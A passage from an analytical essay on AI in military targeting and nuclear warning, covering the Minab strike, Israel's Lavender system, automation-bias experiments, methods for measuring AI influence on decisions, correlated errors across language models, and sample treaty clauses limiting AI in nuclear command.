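These accounts can all be true. People could have left a wrong label in the database, and Maven could then have put the mislabelled building on a list that officers had little time to check. Nobody outside the inquiry can say whether the missile would have hit the school without Maven. The same kind of mistake happens without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to give the military a target in Belgrade that turned out to be the Chinese embassy, and military planners assumed the agency had verified it.

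Staffing may also have mattered. In 2025, the Pentagon ended a programme for reducing civilian casualties. Current and former officials said the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*).

If the reporting on the alerts is right, the software in the Minab case correctly warned that the data was old, and the commanders overrode it. That would make Minab at least partly a case of people trusting a machine too little, though it is often cited as the opposite. The military has responded by adding more AI upstream. The Yeshiva World lists dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the official database. A rule that banned AI from assessing targets would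 also ban these checks.

### Lavender and the Gospel

In Gaza, Israel's military has used two systems called the Gospel, which mainly suggests buildings to strike, and Lavender, which marks people. +972 Magazine, which broke the Lavender story with the Hebrew outlet Local Call in April 2024, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The same investigation reported the 20-second reviews and the error rate of about 10 percent. Its sources said the military calculated that rate by manually checking a random sample of several hundred names.

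The 10 percent figure applies to the software's output before an officer reviewed it. To judge the review, we would need to know how many of the wrong names officers removed, and the sources did not give that number.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently check whether each target meets the legal requirements. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also says the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, it attributes how Israel used Lavender to the confidence level its commanders chose to accept.

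If that explanation is right, the final approval looks no more important, because the decisive human judgment came earlier, when a commander set the score above which a man counted as a militant. Lowering that threshold adds thousands of names to the list, and a larger share of them are mistakes. The officer who later approves one of those names may not know what the threshold was.

### Following wrong advice

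AI advice can distort a decision in four ways:

- people follow advice that is wrong;
- they miss something because the software didn't flag it;
- they anchor on the software's first estimate;
- they choose only from the options on the screen.

Researchers have measured the effect of wrong advice far better than the others.

The largest military-themed experiment is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They ran it in 2022 and published it in 2024. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Automation bias was worst among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among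 those who knew more.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main test used the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians.

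This is encouraging, but West Point's training may not be the reason. The civilians got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, about chance, while the cadets got 77 percent, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the gap remained, but they acknowledge that they can't prove what caused it. The cadets were also volunteers earning a little course credit, not officers in a war.

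The cadets changed their answers about as often when the advice came from a human analyst as when it came from an AI. At least on this task, the danger came from advice in general, so a rule aimed only at AI would leave much of that danger in place.

Experienced professionals can do far worse than the cadets. In 2023, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. Every image came with a suggestion, so these gaps include both the help from good advice and the harm from bad advice.

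The cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image. An officer who opens a list of nominated targets is in the same position as the radiologists, because the label is already on the screen.

### Omissions, anchors and short lists

Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people miss what the software fails to flag, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The classic evidence comes from a 1999 study in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that usually alerted them to events. When the aid failed to flag events, these students missed about 41 percent of them, although the gauges showed the events plainly. Students without the aid missed about 3 percent of the same events.

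In that experiment, the students could still see the missing information on a gauge. When a filter drops a report or a summary leaves out a sentence, the reader has no other source to check, so the laboratory figure may well understate the problem for upstream software.

The evidence on anchoring is solid, but much of it doesn't involve AI. In a 2006 study by Birte Englich and colleagues, German legal professionals rolled a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a three gave about five months on average, and those who rolled a nine gave about eight. If dice can change a sentence by three months, a probability of attack from a respected warning system can presumably change a general's estimate. But a general should give some weight to a good warning system, and it is hard to say how much of the change would be a mistake, just as the dice study had no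 correct sentence to compare the results with.

Researchers have studied option lists less. A 1994 study of flight planning by Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy comes closest to the military case. Aviation professionals who received a computer's route suggestion were more likely to settle on a poor route than those who had to sketch their own. An early suggestion may therefore cut short the search for alternatives, but a flight plan is very different from a book of nuclear strike options.

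The largest gap in the evidence is how summaries affect decisions. To measure this, researchers would need to have one group of officers read all the reports and another read only the summary, and to know which omitted fact should have changed the decision. Neither the nine-country study nor the West Point experiment did anything like this, since both gave people a single explicit recommendation. The best evidence on automation bias therefore covers recommending and assessing, but barely covers summarising or generating options, the two roles that existing rules also handle worst.

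### Ignoring good advice

People also reject correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 45 percent of AI-advice trials among civilians and 44 percent among cadets, far above their figures for automation bias. The comparison looks doubtful. The cadets had 516 AI-advice trials, and the advice should have been right in about half of them, so the 229 cases counted as aversion would be almost nine in ten of the trials with correct advice. That rate is implausible unless the count includes cadets who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

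Some cases outside the laboratory are clearer. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. People who are able to override software may do so even when it is right.

The strongest evidence that upstream AI can help comes from Swedish breast-cancer screening. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, with detection results published in 2025, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's marks to help them. Radiologists still decided whom to recall. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, while doing 44 percent less reading and with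 hardly any increase in false positives.

The software in that trial had a great deal of influence because it assessed every case and determined how much human attention each received. It worked because researchers could compare its results with later diagnoses. Targeting software rarely gets such feedback, and nuclear warning software has never been tested against a real attack.

### Do the remedies work?

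Training is the most popular remedy, and the West Point results are consistent with it working. The mammography results are less encouraging, since radiologists with long experience still went wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But experience in reading images may not be the same as practice in catching a machine's mistakes.

Telling people how much to trust the software has had mixed results. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. That reaction was sensible given the description, but the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate. A confidence label influences people whether or not it is true, so a badly calibrated label could do more harm than having no label. At Minab,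 commanders reportedly had an accurate warning about the data and went ahead anyway.

Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's preserves some independence. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists, some of whom had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore leads people to reject some good advice along with the bad. That tradeoff seems worthwhile where a false alarm could start a war, and less clearly so where the software is much better than the person.

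A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software makes fewer mistakes, but people are less likely to catch the ones that remain. The total number of errors may still fall, but the human check becomes less valuable, so a rule that relies on it may become less effective as the software improves.

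### What a final approval can catch

Suppose five of the 50 targets on an officer's list are wrong. If the officer follows wrong advice as rarely as the cadets did, fewer than one of the five would be approved on average. At the error rate of the most experienced radiologists, nearly three would be approved, and at that of the least experienced, four. The tasks are too different for these figures to be forecasts, but they show how much the value of an approval step can vary under the same rule.

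The cadets' rate is also the least realistic of these for a targeting office. Each cadet had looked at the aircraft, formed a view and could check the advice against the picture. An officer who clicks once to approve all 50 has done none of this. For officers to match the cadets' results, an approval rule would have to give them the original evidence and time to look at it, and require them to record a judgment before seeing the software's answer. Officers can't fully meet that last requirement when the software found the target in the first place, as in most of Maven's work.

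An approval step can do little about information the approver never sees. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 note would have changed the decision, but it was stored in a tool that the targeting database couldn't read. A more attentive officer at the end of the chain would have helped only by looking for newer information.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides. Cohen reports that by early July, more than four months after the strike, the military had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy attack. A US official said the internal investigation was meant to replace it. When there are hundreds of strikes a day, checking afterwards can at least prevent the next mistake. After a nuclear launch order, there is no second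 case in which to apply what was learned, so anyone who relies on a president's final approval has to know beforehand that the warning behind it is sound.

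## Can AI influence be defined precisely enough to test?

A law about "material influence" or a "principal basis" works only if someone can determine how much a piece of software influenced a decision. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing what people decide with and without the software, looking for the causes of a single decision, and tracking how much information reaches the person who decides. All three methods give clear answers in small examples but are harder to apply to targeting and nuclear warning.

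### With and without the software

Suppose officers approve 5 percent of possible targets when they work without software, and 60 percent of similar targets when software recommends a strike. The counterfactual effect is the probability of approval with the recommendation minus the probability without it, or 55 percentage points here. The two groups of targets have to be alike, since the software could otherwise raise the approval rate just by selecting targets that officers would have approved anyway.

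The 55 points depend on comparing the software with nothing. Other baselines, with equally invented figures, give very different answers.

| What the officer would otherwise have had | Approval rate | Effect of the software |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 5% | 55 points |
| An older program's recommendation | 50% | 10 points |
| A human analyst's recommendation | 58% | 2 points |

All three results are correct, but a developer would quote the last one and a critic the first. The software could still be important despite the 2-point effect, since it may have taken over nearly all the influence the analyst used to have.

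The result also depends on whether the test removes an output or changes it. In the earlier case of five AI summaries that all omit the other side's exercise, removing one summary makes no difference, but correcting one would inform the officer of the exercise.

An average effect can also hide influence. Suppose the software makes officers 30 percentage points more likely to approve real targets and 30 points less likely to approve civilian buildings. With equal numbers of each, the average effect on approval is zero, even though the software improves decisions in both groups. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, reject the average effect as a general measure of causal strength because of cases like this.

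The best way to measure the effect is a randomised trial. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a design in which a judge receives an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases. Researchers can then compare the decisions made by the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone. The design assumes that a recommendation in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. This is doubtful in an operations room, where officers who have used such an algorithm all week may still think in its terms after someone switches it off.

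Software also changes faster than researchers can run trials. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use data from an old trial to calculate a range for a new model's effect on outcomes. The range depends on assumptions, for example that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. Trial data can refute these assumptions but can't prove them. The method works best when someone can establish the right answer afterwards, so it suits medicine better than nuclear warning.

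### The causes of a single decision

An inquiry can't determine from an average effect whether the software caused a particular strike. Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which the software is a cause if the strike would not have happened without it.

The but-for test fails when there are backups. Suppose three sensors all report an attack, and an alarm sounds if at least two of them do. The alarm would still have sounded if any one report had been missing, so by this test none of the sensors caused it.

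Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* proposes a definition of "actual cause" that handles such cases by allowing changes to the rest of the situation. If one of the other sensors had stayed silent, this sensor's report would have been decisive, so it counts as a cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a component's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make it decisive. Here N is 1, so each sensor has responsibility 1/2. In an election won 11–0, each voter has responsibility 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before one vote mattered. In a 6–5 result, each voter on the winning side has responsibility 1.

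A rule that capped the responsibility of each component would be easy to evade. An army could run eleven copies of one model, have them vote, and report that each copy had a responsibility of only 1/6 for a unanimous alarm. An inspector who treated the copies as a single component would put its responsibility at 1, and the European Commission's whole-system assessment would support the inspector. But the definition does not determine which description is right. Halpern and Pearl accept that every causal claim is relative to a model of the situation, and *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) acknowledges that causal judgments are therefore partly subjective.

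Timing can also change the result. If the third report arrived after the alarm sounded, a model that includes the order of arrival assigns no responsibility to the sensor that sent it.

The definition has changed twice. Under the third version, in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), no sensor in the example is a cause by itself, but any two together are. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the "right" one, but a court would have to choose one.

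Responsibility is also calculated after the event. Chockler and Halpern's forward-looking version, degree of blame, averages responsibility over the situations a person considers possible beforehand. If ten marksmen fire and each knows only that one of the ten rifles has a live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. To calculate blame for a warning system, someone would have to list the possible crises and give each a probability.

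### What the officer can no longer find out

An officer who sees only what the software passes on can't recover what it discarded. The mathematical version of this is the data processing inequality, which is the theorem that no calculation on data can increase the information they contain about something else.

Suppose a satellite reading could come from a missile attack, a missile test, sunlight on clouds or a forest fire, all equally likely, and the raw data distinguish all four. Identifying the cause takes two bits of information, equivalent to two yes-or-no answers. If the software displays only "launch" or "no launch", the officer receives only one bit and can't tell from the word "launch" whether the missile is part of an attack or a test.

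This doesn't prove that software leaves officers worse informed. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages that contain the enemy's plans. A reader who can't decrypt them learns nothing. Decryption adds no information in the mathematical sense, but it makes the information usable. Similarly, an officer can't interpret raw infrared data or read 1,000 reports overnight, so a filter can be very helpful and still hide something important. The officer may also have another source, such as a telephone line to a radar station, and the inequality doesn't limit what arrives that way.

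*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to calculate the human share of a decision. The share is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the software's output is known, divided by the uncertainty before it was known. It ranges from 0, when the output perfectly predicts the decision, to 1, when the output doesn't help predict it at all. Suppose the software labels half of all objects as targets. If the officer's decision matches each label 90 percent of the time, the human share is about 47 percent. At 99 percent, it falls to about 8 percent.

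Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon whose operator is fully rational and has an independent view of each object. The human share falls below 20 percent once the software is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, where sensitivity is the ability to tell targets from other objects. Leaving time pressure aside, the share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it, because the same information is available either way. They conclude that people contribute significantly only when they add something the software lacks, such as an independent source of information. These findings are a serious problem for any rule that relies on a human approval step.

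But a low human share doesn't prove that the officer is deferring to the software. An officer who checks every case independently will nearly always agree with the software if both are nearly always right. The formula gives this officer the same score as one who never checks, and it gives a perfect score of 1 to an officer who decides by tossing a coin.

Asking officers how much they contributed wouldn't establish how much the AI influenced a decision. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports experiments in which people's sense of responsibility did not mainly reflect their actual contribution.

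### Two alarms with one cause

An independent source matters most when the event is rare. Suppose one in 100,000 of the events a warning system examines is a real attack. Its detector catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm for 0.1 percent of harmless events. Out of ten million events, 100 are attacks. The detector raises an alarm for 99 of them and for about 10,000 harmless events. Only about 1 percent of alarms (99 in 10,099) are therefore real attacks, even though the detector makes few mistakes.

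A second detector that is just as accurate, and makes its mistakes independently of the first, would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones. After two alarms, the chance of attack would be 98 in 108, or about 91 percent.

If both alarms come from one shared model, any error that triggers the first also triggers the second. The second alarm then confirms all 10,000 false alarms, and the chance of attack stays near 1 percent. The officer sees two confirmations in both cases, and nothing on the screen shows whether the chance of attack is 91 percent or 1 percent.

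If even 1 percent of the first detector's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second, the chance of attack after two alarms drops from 91 percent to about 47 percent. If 10 percent do, it drops to about 9 percent.

American warning officers have relied on this kind of independence. The satellites detect a missile's heat and the radars track the missile itself, so the same fault is unlikely to fool both. On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. According to Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, staff concluded within minutes that the warning was false, for three reasons:

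- the sensors themselves showed no missiles;
- the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack;
- different command posts were seeing different numbers.

A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment was randomly replacing zeros with 2s in messages. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that officers had ended the November 1979 false alarm in a similar way, by checking the raw satellite data and the radars.

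If an AI model had made the mistake in 1980, two of these three clues might have been missing, because a model can produce a plausible-looking attack and could send the same picture to every command post. Only the direct data from the sensors would still have shown the error. One fix after the incident was to tell the duty officer to compare those data with NORAD's, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. A program installed to recognise the error was less successful, failing to do so immediately when the error recurred on 6 June, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

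Using models from different companies provides only limited independence, because their errors are often similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The three models are now old, but better ones may be no more independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

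Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that the answers of five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

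None of these studies involved missile warning, where models could read different sensors. Using different sensors would probably help more than using different suppliers, since two models from rival companies can both misread the same satellite image.

### Missing options, small effects and rare crises

All three kinds of measure usually take the available choices as given. Suppose software lists three possible strikes and omits the option of waiting for another satellite pass. If the officer ignores the software's ranking and chooses freely among the three, the ranking has no effect and the human share of the choice is 100 percent. Yet the software has removed the option that might have prevented a mistake. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave alternative actions out of their definition and say that a moral judgment of Truman's use of the atomic bomb would have to consider such alternatives.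 A counterfactual test can detect the effect of a missing option only if someone thinks to add it and compare the results.

Small effects can also add up. If ten tools each raise the chance of approval by 4 points and the effects add, together they raise it from 5 to 45 percent. A rule that ignored effects below 5 points would exempt every one of them. Testing the tools one at a time can also miss their joint effect entirely because, as Janzing and colleagues note, a set of influences can matter even when each has zero strength by itself. In the three-sensor example, removing any one report changes nothing, but removing two stops the alarm. Testers would therefore have to remove groups of tools, and ten tools can form 1,023 groups.

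Rare crises are the hardest problem. A detector that raises no alarm for 99.9 percent of events provides, on average, about a hundredth of a bit of information per event. By that measure it has almost no influence, but one of its alarms could start a war. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the influence a channel has in practice from its potential influence, the most it could have if its inputs were different. Potential influence matters more for nuclear warning, but it is hard to estimate from sparse data because it can depend on inputs that rarely or never occur.

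NORAD's records show how sparse the data are. In the 18 months to June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and four higher-level Threat Assessment Conferences, but there was no attack. Such records can show how often a detector gives false alarms, but not whether it catches 99 percent of attacks. Tests with simulated attacks depend on how well the designers guessed what a real attack would look like.

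### What testers can establish before deployment

The easiest property to check is whether a person can reach the evidence without going through the model. An inspector with access to the system can trace the data links and ask an officer to retrieve a sensor reading, and doesn't need to estimate any probabilities. Testers can also plant a report that the filter will discard and see whether staff can recover it.

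Shared failures are testable too. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of failures two programs share with the number expected by chance. If each program fails 10 of 100 tests, chance predicts one shared failure (10 × 10 ÷ 100), so six would suggest that the programs tend to fail together. Combining three or five AI-written programs by majority vote produced less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

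Testers could do the same with recorded false alarms. Suppose they take 300 harmless events that set off one warning model, and none of them sets off the second. They can be about 95 percent confident that the second model shares fewer than 1 percent of the first one's false alarms. With the other figures from the warning example, alarms from both models would then mean at least a roughly even chance of attack. That is useful, but it falls far short of establishing the 91 percent that full independence would give. The result also applies only to the kinds of events in the recordings.

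Testers can choose a baseline in advance, then measure the counterfactual effect in exercises by giving the recommendation to some officers and withholding it from others. To look for missing options, they can have a second team draw up its own list before seeing the software's. Both tests are worth doing, but an update to the model could make the results outdated, and the second team may overlook the same option the software did.

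Nobody can measure in advance how much a model's output will influence a president during a real attack, so a limit such as "no more than 20 percent AI influence" would be impossible to verify for nuclear use. Such a limit is more realistic for targeting, where officers make hundreds of similar decisions and an army could compare those made with and without the software. The army would still have to specify the baseline and work out afterwards which targets were real.

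## Which wordings reach upstream systems without banning all of them?

Nobody can verify a percentage limit on AI influence over nuclear use, so drafters have to limit something else, such as the final order, the evidence behind it or the jobs that software may do. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). Two governments could run the same warning software and disagree about whether it was reckless. The laureates' declaration is clearer that an automated system "should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon" (Aleteia, *Nobel laureates call for end of AI assisted nuclear arms race*, 2026), but that wording doesn't restrict any upstream software.

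### Seven sample clauses

The table gives a one-sentence clause for each of seven drafting techniques. The clauses are illustrations, and no government has proposed them. The reserved decision in these clauses is the use of a nuclear weapon or the choice of a human target.

| Technique | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Final act | Only a person may give the order that carries out a reserved decision. |
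| Sole basis | Nobody may take a reserved decision based solely on the output of AI systems. |
| Principal basis | Nobody may take a reserved decision if the output of AI systems is a principal basis for it. |
| Material influence | No AI system may materially influence a reserved decision, except by translating, indexing or retrieving documents. |
| Named roles | No AI system may recommend the use of a nuclear weapon or select a target for one. |
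| Separate channel | Whoever takes a reserved decision must first receive evidence and options that no AI system has processed. |
| Risk limit | The probability of an accidental nuclear launch must stay below 1 in 10,000,000 per year, whatever systems a country uses. |

The next table applies these clauses to the six roles in the nuclear chain. "Conditions" means the clause allows AI in that role only under certain conditions.

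| Technique | Detecting | Summarising | Assessing | Generating options | Recommending | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final act | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Conditions |
| Sole basis | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Untouched |
| Principal basis | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Untouched |
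| Material influence | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Untouched |
| Named roles | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Conditions | Banned | Untouched |
| Separate channel | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Untouched |
| Risk limit | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions |

### What each clause bans needlessly and what it misses

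The final-act clause bans almost nothing that anyone would want to keep, but it doesn't cover anything upstream, such as an AI estimate that nobody has checked.

The sole-basis clause is only slightly stricter, since a second reason is nearly always available in a crisis. A general can say that relations had been worsening for weeks, so the decision did not rest on the AI warning alone. The clause forbids acting on a correct AI warning that has no other support, but few people would want a president to do that.

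The principal-basis clause is too broad for nuclear warning systems. Leaders learn of a missile launch through sensors, so if AI interprets the readings, its output will be a principal basis for almost any response. The clause would come close to banning AI detection, even where AI rejects false alarms better than older software does. Neither this clause nor the sole-basis clause covers AI that filters out reports, because leaders can't base a decision on a report they never received.

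The material-influence clause covers filters, but it needlessly bans software that removes false alarms, since stopping an alarm influences the decision as much as raising one. It also doesn't cover errors in the exempt tasks, such as a mistranslated intercept that makes a military exercise sound like an attack.

The named-roles clause misses any role its drafters left out. A program barred from recommending a strike could still report a 97 percent probability of attack, which few generals would treat as neutral information. The sample clause also needlessly bans some uses, such as software proposing military targets further from cities than the ones human planners had chosen.

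The separate-channel clause bans no AI, but complying with it is expensive because a government would have to maintain sensors, data links and trained staff for the second channel, even if AI did the same work better. A government could also satisfy the clause with a channel nobody uses, such as a telephone line to a radar station that the staff have stopped calling.

The risk limit can block an improvement. Suppose a country with no AI in its warning system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accidental launch each year, and an AI filter would halve it. The country would break the rule with or without the filter, so the rule doesn't reward installing one. The limit also doesn't cover failures that nobody thought to include in the calculation.

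### Four ways round a rule

A government or an army can obey the wording of a rule and still defeat its purpose. A person can approve the software's output without checking it, and commanders can leave people too little time to disagree. Developers can split one system into parts that each look harmless, or relabel a recommendation as information.

The table shows which of these the sample clauses would stop.

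| Technique | Nominal approval | Splitting | Relabelling | Too little time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final act | No | Nothing to evade | Nothing to evade | No |
| Sole basis | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Principal basis | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Material influence | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Named roles | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Separate channel | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk limit | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

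Nominal approval undermines clauses that depend on what a person does. An officer who approves 50 targets with one click complies with the final-act clause, and can claim a quick look at the list as a second basis for the decision. The principal-basis clause forbids such an approval, but enforcing it would require proof of how little the officer contributed. Approval makes no difference to the material-influence and named-roles clauses, because they limit what the software may do. The risk limit will expose a nominal check if the calculation uses error rates measured in exercises, but not if it assumes that officers catch 99 percent of errors.

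Splitting work among several programs can evade a prohibition that refers to "an AI system" rather than "AI systems". The sole-basis and principal-basis samples use the plural, so all AI output counts together. If they used the singular, a general could cite one program as an independent reason for trusting another. The named-roles sample uses the singular, so splitting defeats it. One program could list possible targets, another could score them, and a third could sort the list by score. No single program would have selected a target, but the planner would still get a ranked list. The material-influence sample has the same weakness. Whole-system assessment would fix both.

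Rules that list specific AI roles are the easiest to evade by relabelling a system. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, describes one display with a green box reading "missile fueling identified" and another with a flashing red box reading "missile launch preparation detected". Neither recommends anything, but the red box conveys far more urgency. Similarly, a ranked search result can pass as "retrieving documents" under the material-influence clause.

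People can also relabel AI output as human work. If an analyst pastes a model's summary into a report and signs it, the report may enter the separate channel without its readers knowing that AI wrote the summary. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, similarly warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may not know that AI in intelligence or conventional systems has shaped their view of events. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

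Lack of time is the hardest of the four to fix through wording. In May 2025, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, one of which struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues recount that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A separate channel is of little use in 45 seconds. A ban on AI recommendations would still apply, but people would have no time to question the AI assessments it allowed.

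Changing how nuclear forces operate may do more here than restricting software. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) calls on states to extend decision time and move away from launch-on-warning, the practice of firing before incoming missiles land. Participants in the workshop said that governments can create decision time without AI, and worried that AI might shorten it because fast analysis encourages fast decisions.

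### The case for a narrow line

A narrow wording, such as the final-act clause, is clear and still allows useful warning tools. It is also the wording that nuclear-armed states are closest to accepting. In 2024, China affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia reported in May 2026 that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association. In September, American and Chinese security experts proposed safeguards for military AI that build on the 2024 principle (The News International, *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, 2026).

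Shanahan calls automating launch authority "relatively easy to proscribe". Governments have found it easy to disavow the idea but have not yet formally committed to renouncing it, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). A narrow treaty would at least turn these political statements into an obligation.

The Federation of American Scientists observes that debates about AI in nuclear systems become less "theological" when experts discuss specific uses, and suggests starting with those that most, if not all, informed observers would consider unacceptable. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* assesses specific nuclear functions and concludes that governments should avoid automating a retaliatory launch.

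Even a narrow ban needs careful drafting. Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal, but they add that it might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Otherwise, a government could escape the ban by calling its system conventional.

The best objection to a narrow line is that it bans something governments are unlikely to do anyway. According to Su and colleagues, some officials from countries without nuclear weapons have warned in closed meetings that emphasizing human control could make human decisions to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

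Supporters of the narrow line can answer that governments change their minds. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some analysts already favour delegating nuclear decisions to automated systems, and cites an article arguing that America needs a "dead hand", a system that could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. A ban is easier to agree on before anyone has built such a system, which is a good reason to adopt the narrow line but not a reason to reject a broader one.

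### The case for a wider line

The main argument for covering more upstream systems is that their errors can mislead even a leader who has full control of the final order. Shanahan adds that in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. Any rule that relies on a leader to doubt the intelligence therefore has to make sure someone examines the evidence earlier.

A wider wording may be acceptable to nuclear powers. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States said in a report for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. Unlike the 2022 version, the promise as quoted is not limited to "critical" actions. But two weeks after the conference ended, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which does not repeat the promise, so the report is evidence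 of what the United States was willing to say but not of what binds it now.

Opponents reply that a broader ban would deprive leaders of useful tools. The workshop's participants suggest a way to limit that loss. They put maintenance and early warning among the lower-risk uses, at least with older kinds of AI, and planning, targeting and decision support among the higher-risk ones. They were also less worried about output that people have time to check. The Arms Control Association proposes a similar division. It would bar AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans and from "adaptive" targeting, in which software proposes new targets during a conflict, but would let AI assist early warning if it had no physical connection to launch authority.

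Another objection is that AI will change too fast for a detailed rule. Perry World House answers that the speed at which armed forces adopt AI matters more than the speed at which AI improves, so an agreement would have years to take effect. That is plausible for satellites and command centres, but less so for software that arrives by update. For example, the Pentagon moved all its Maven work off Anthropic's models within months of its dispute with the company.

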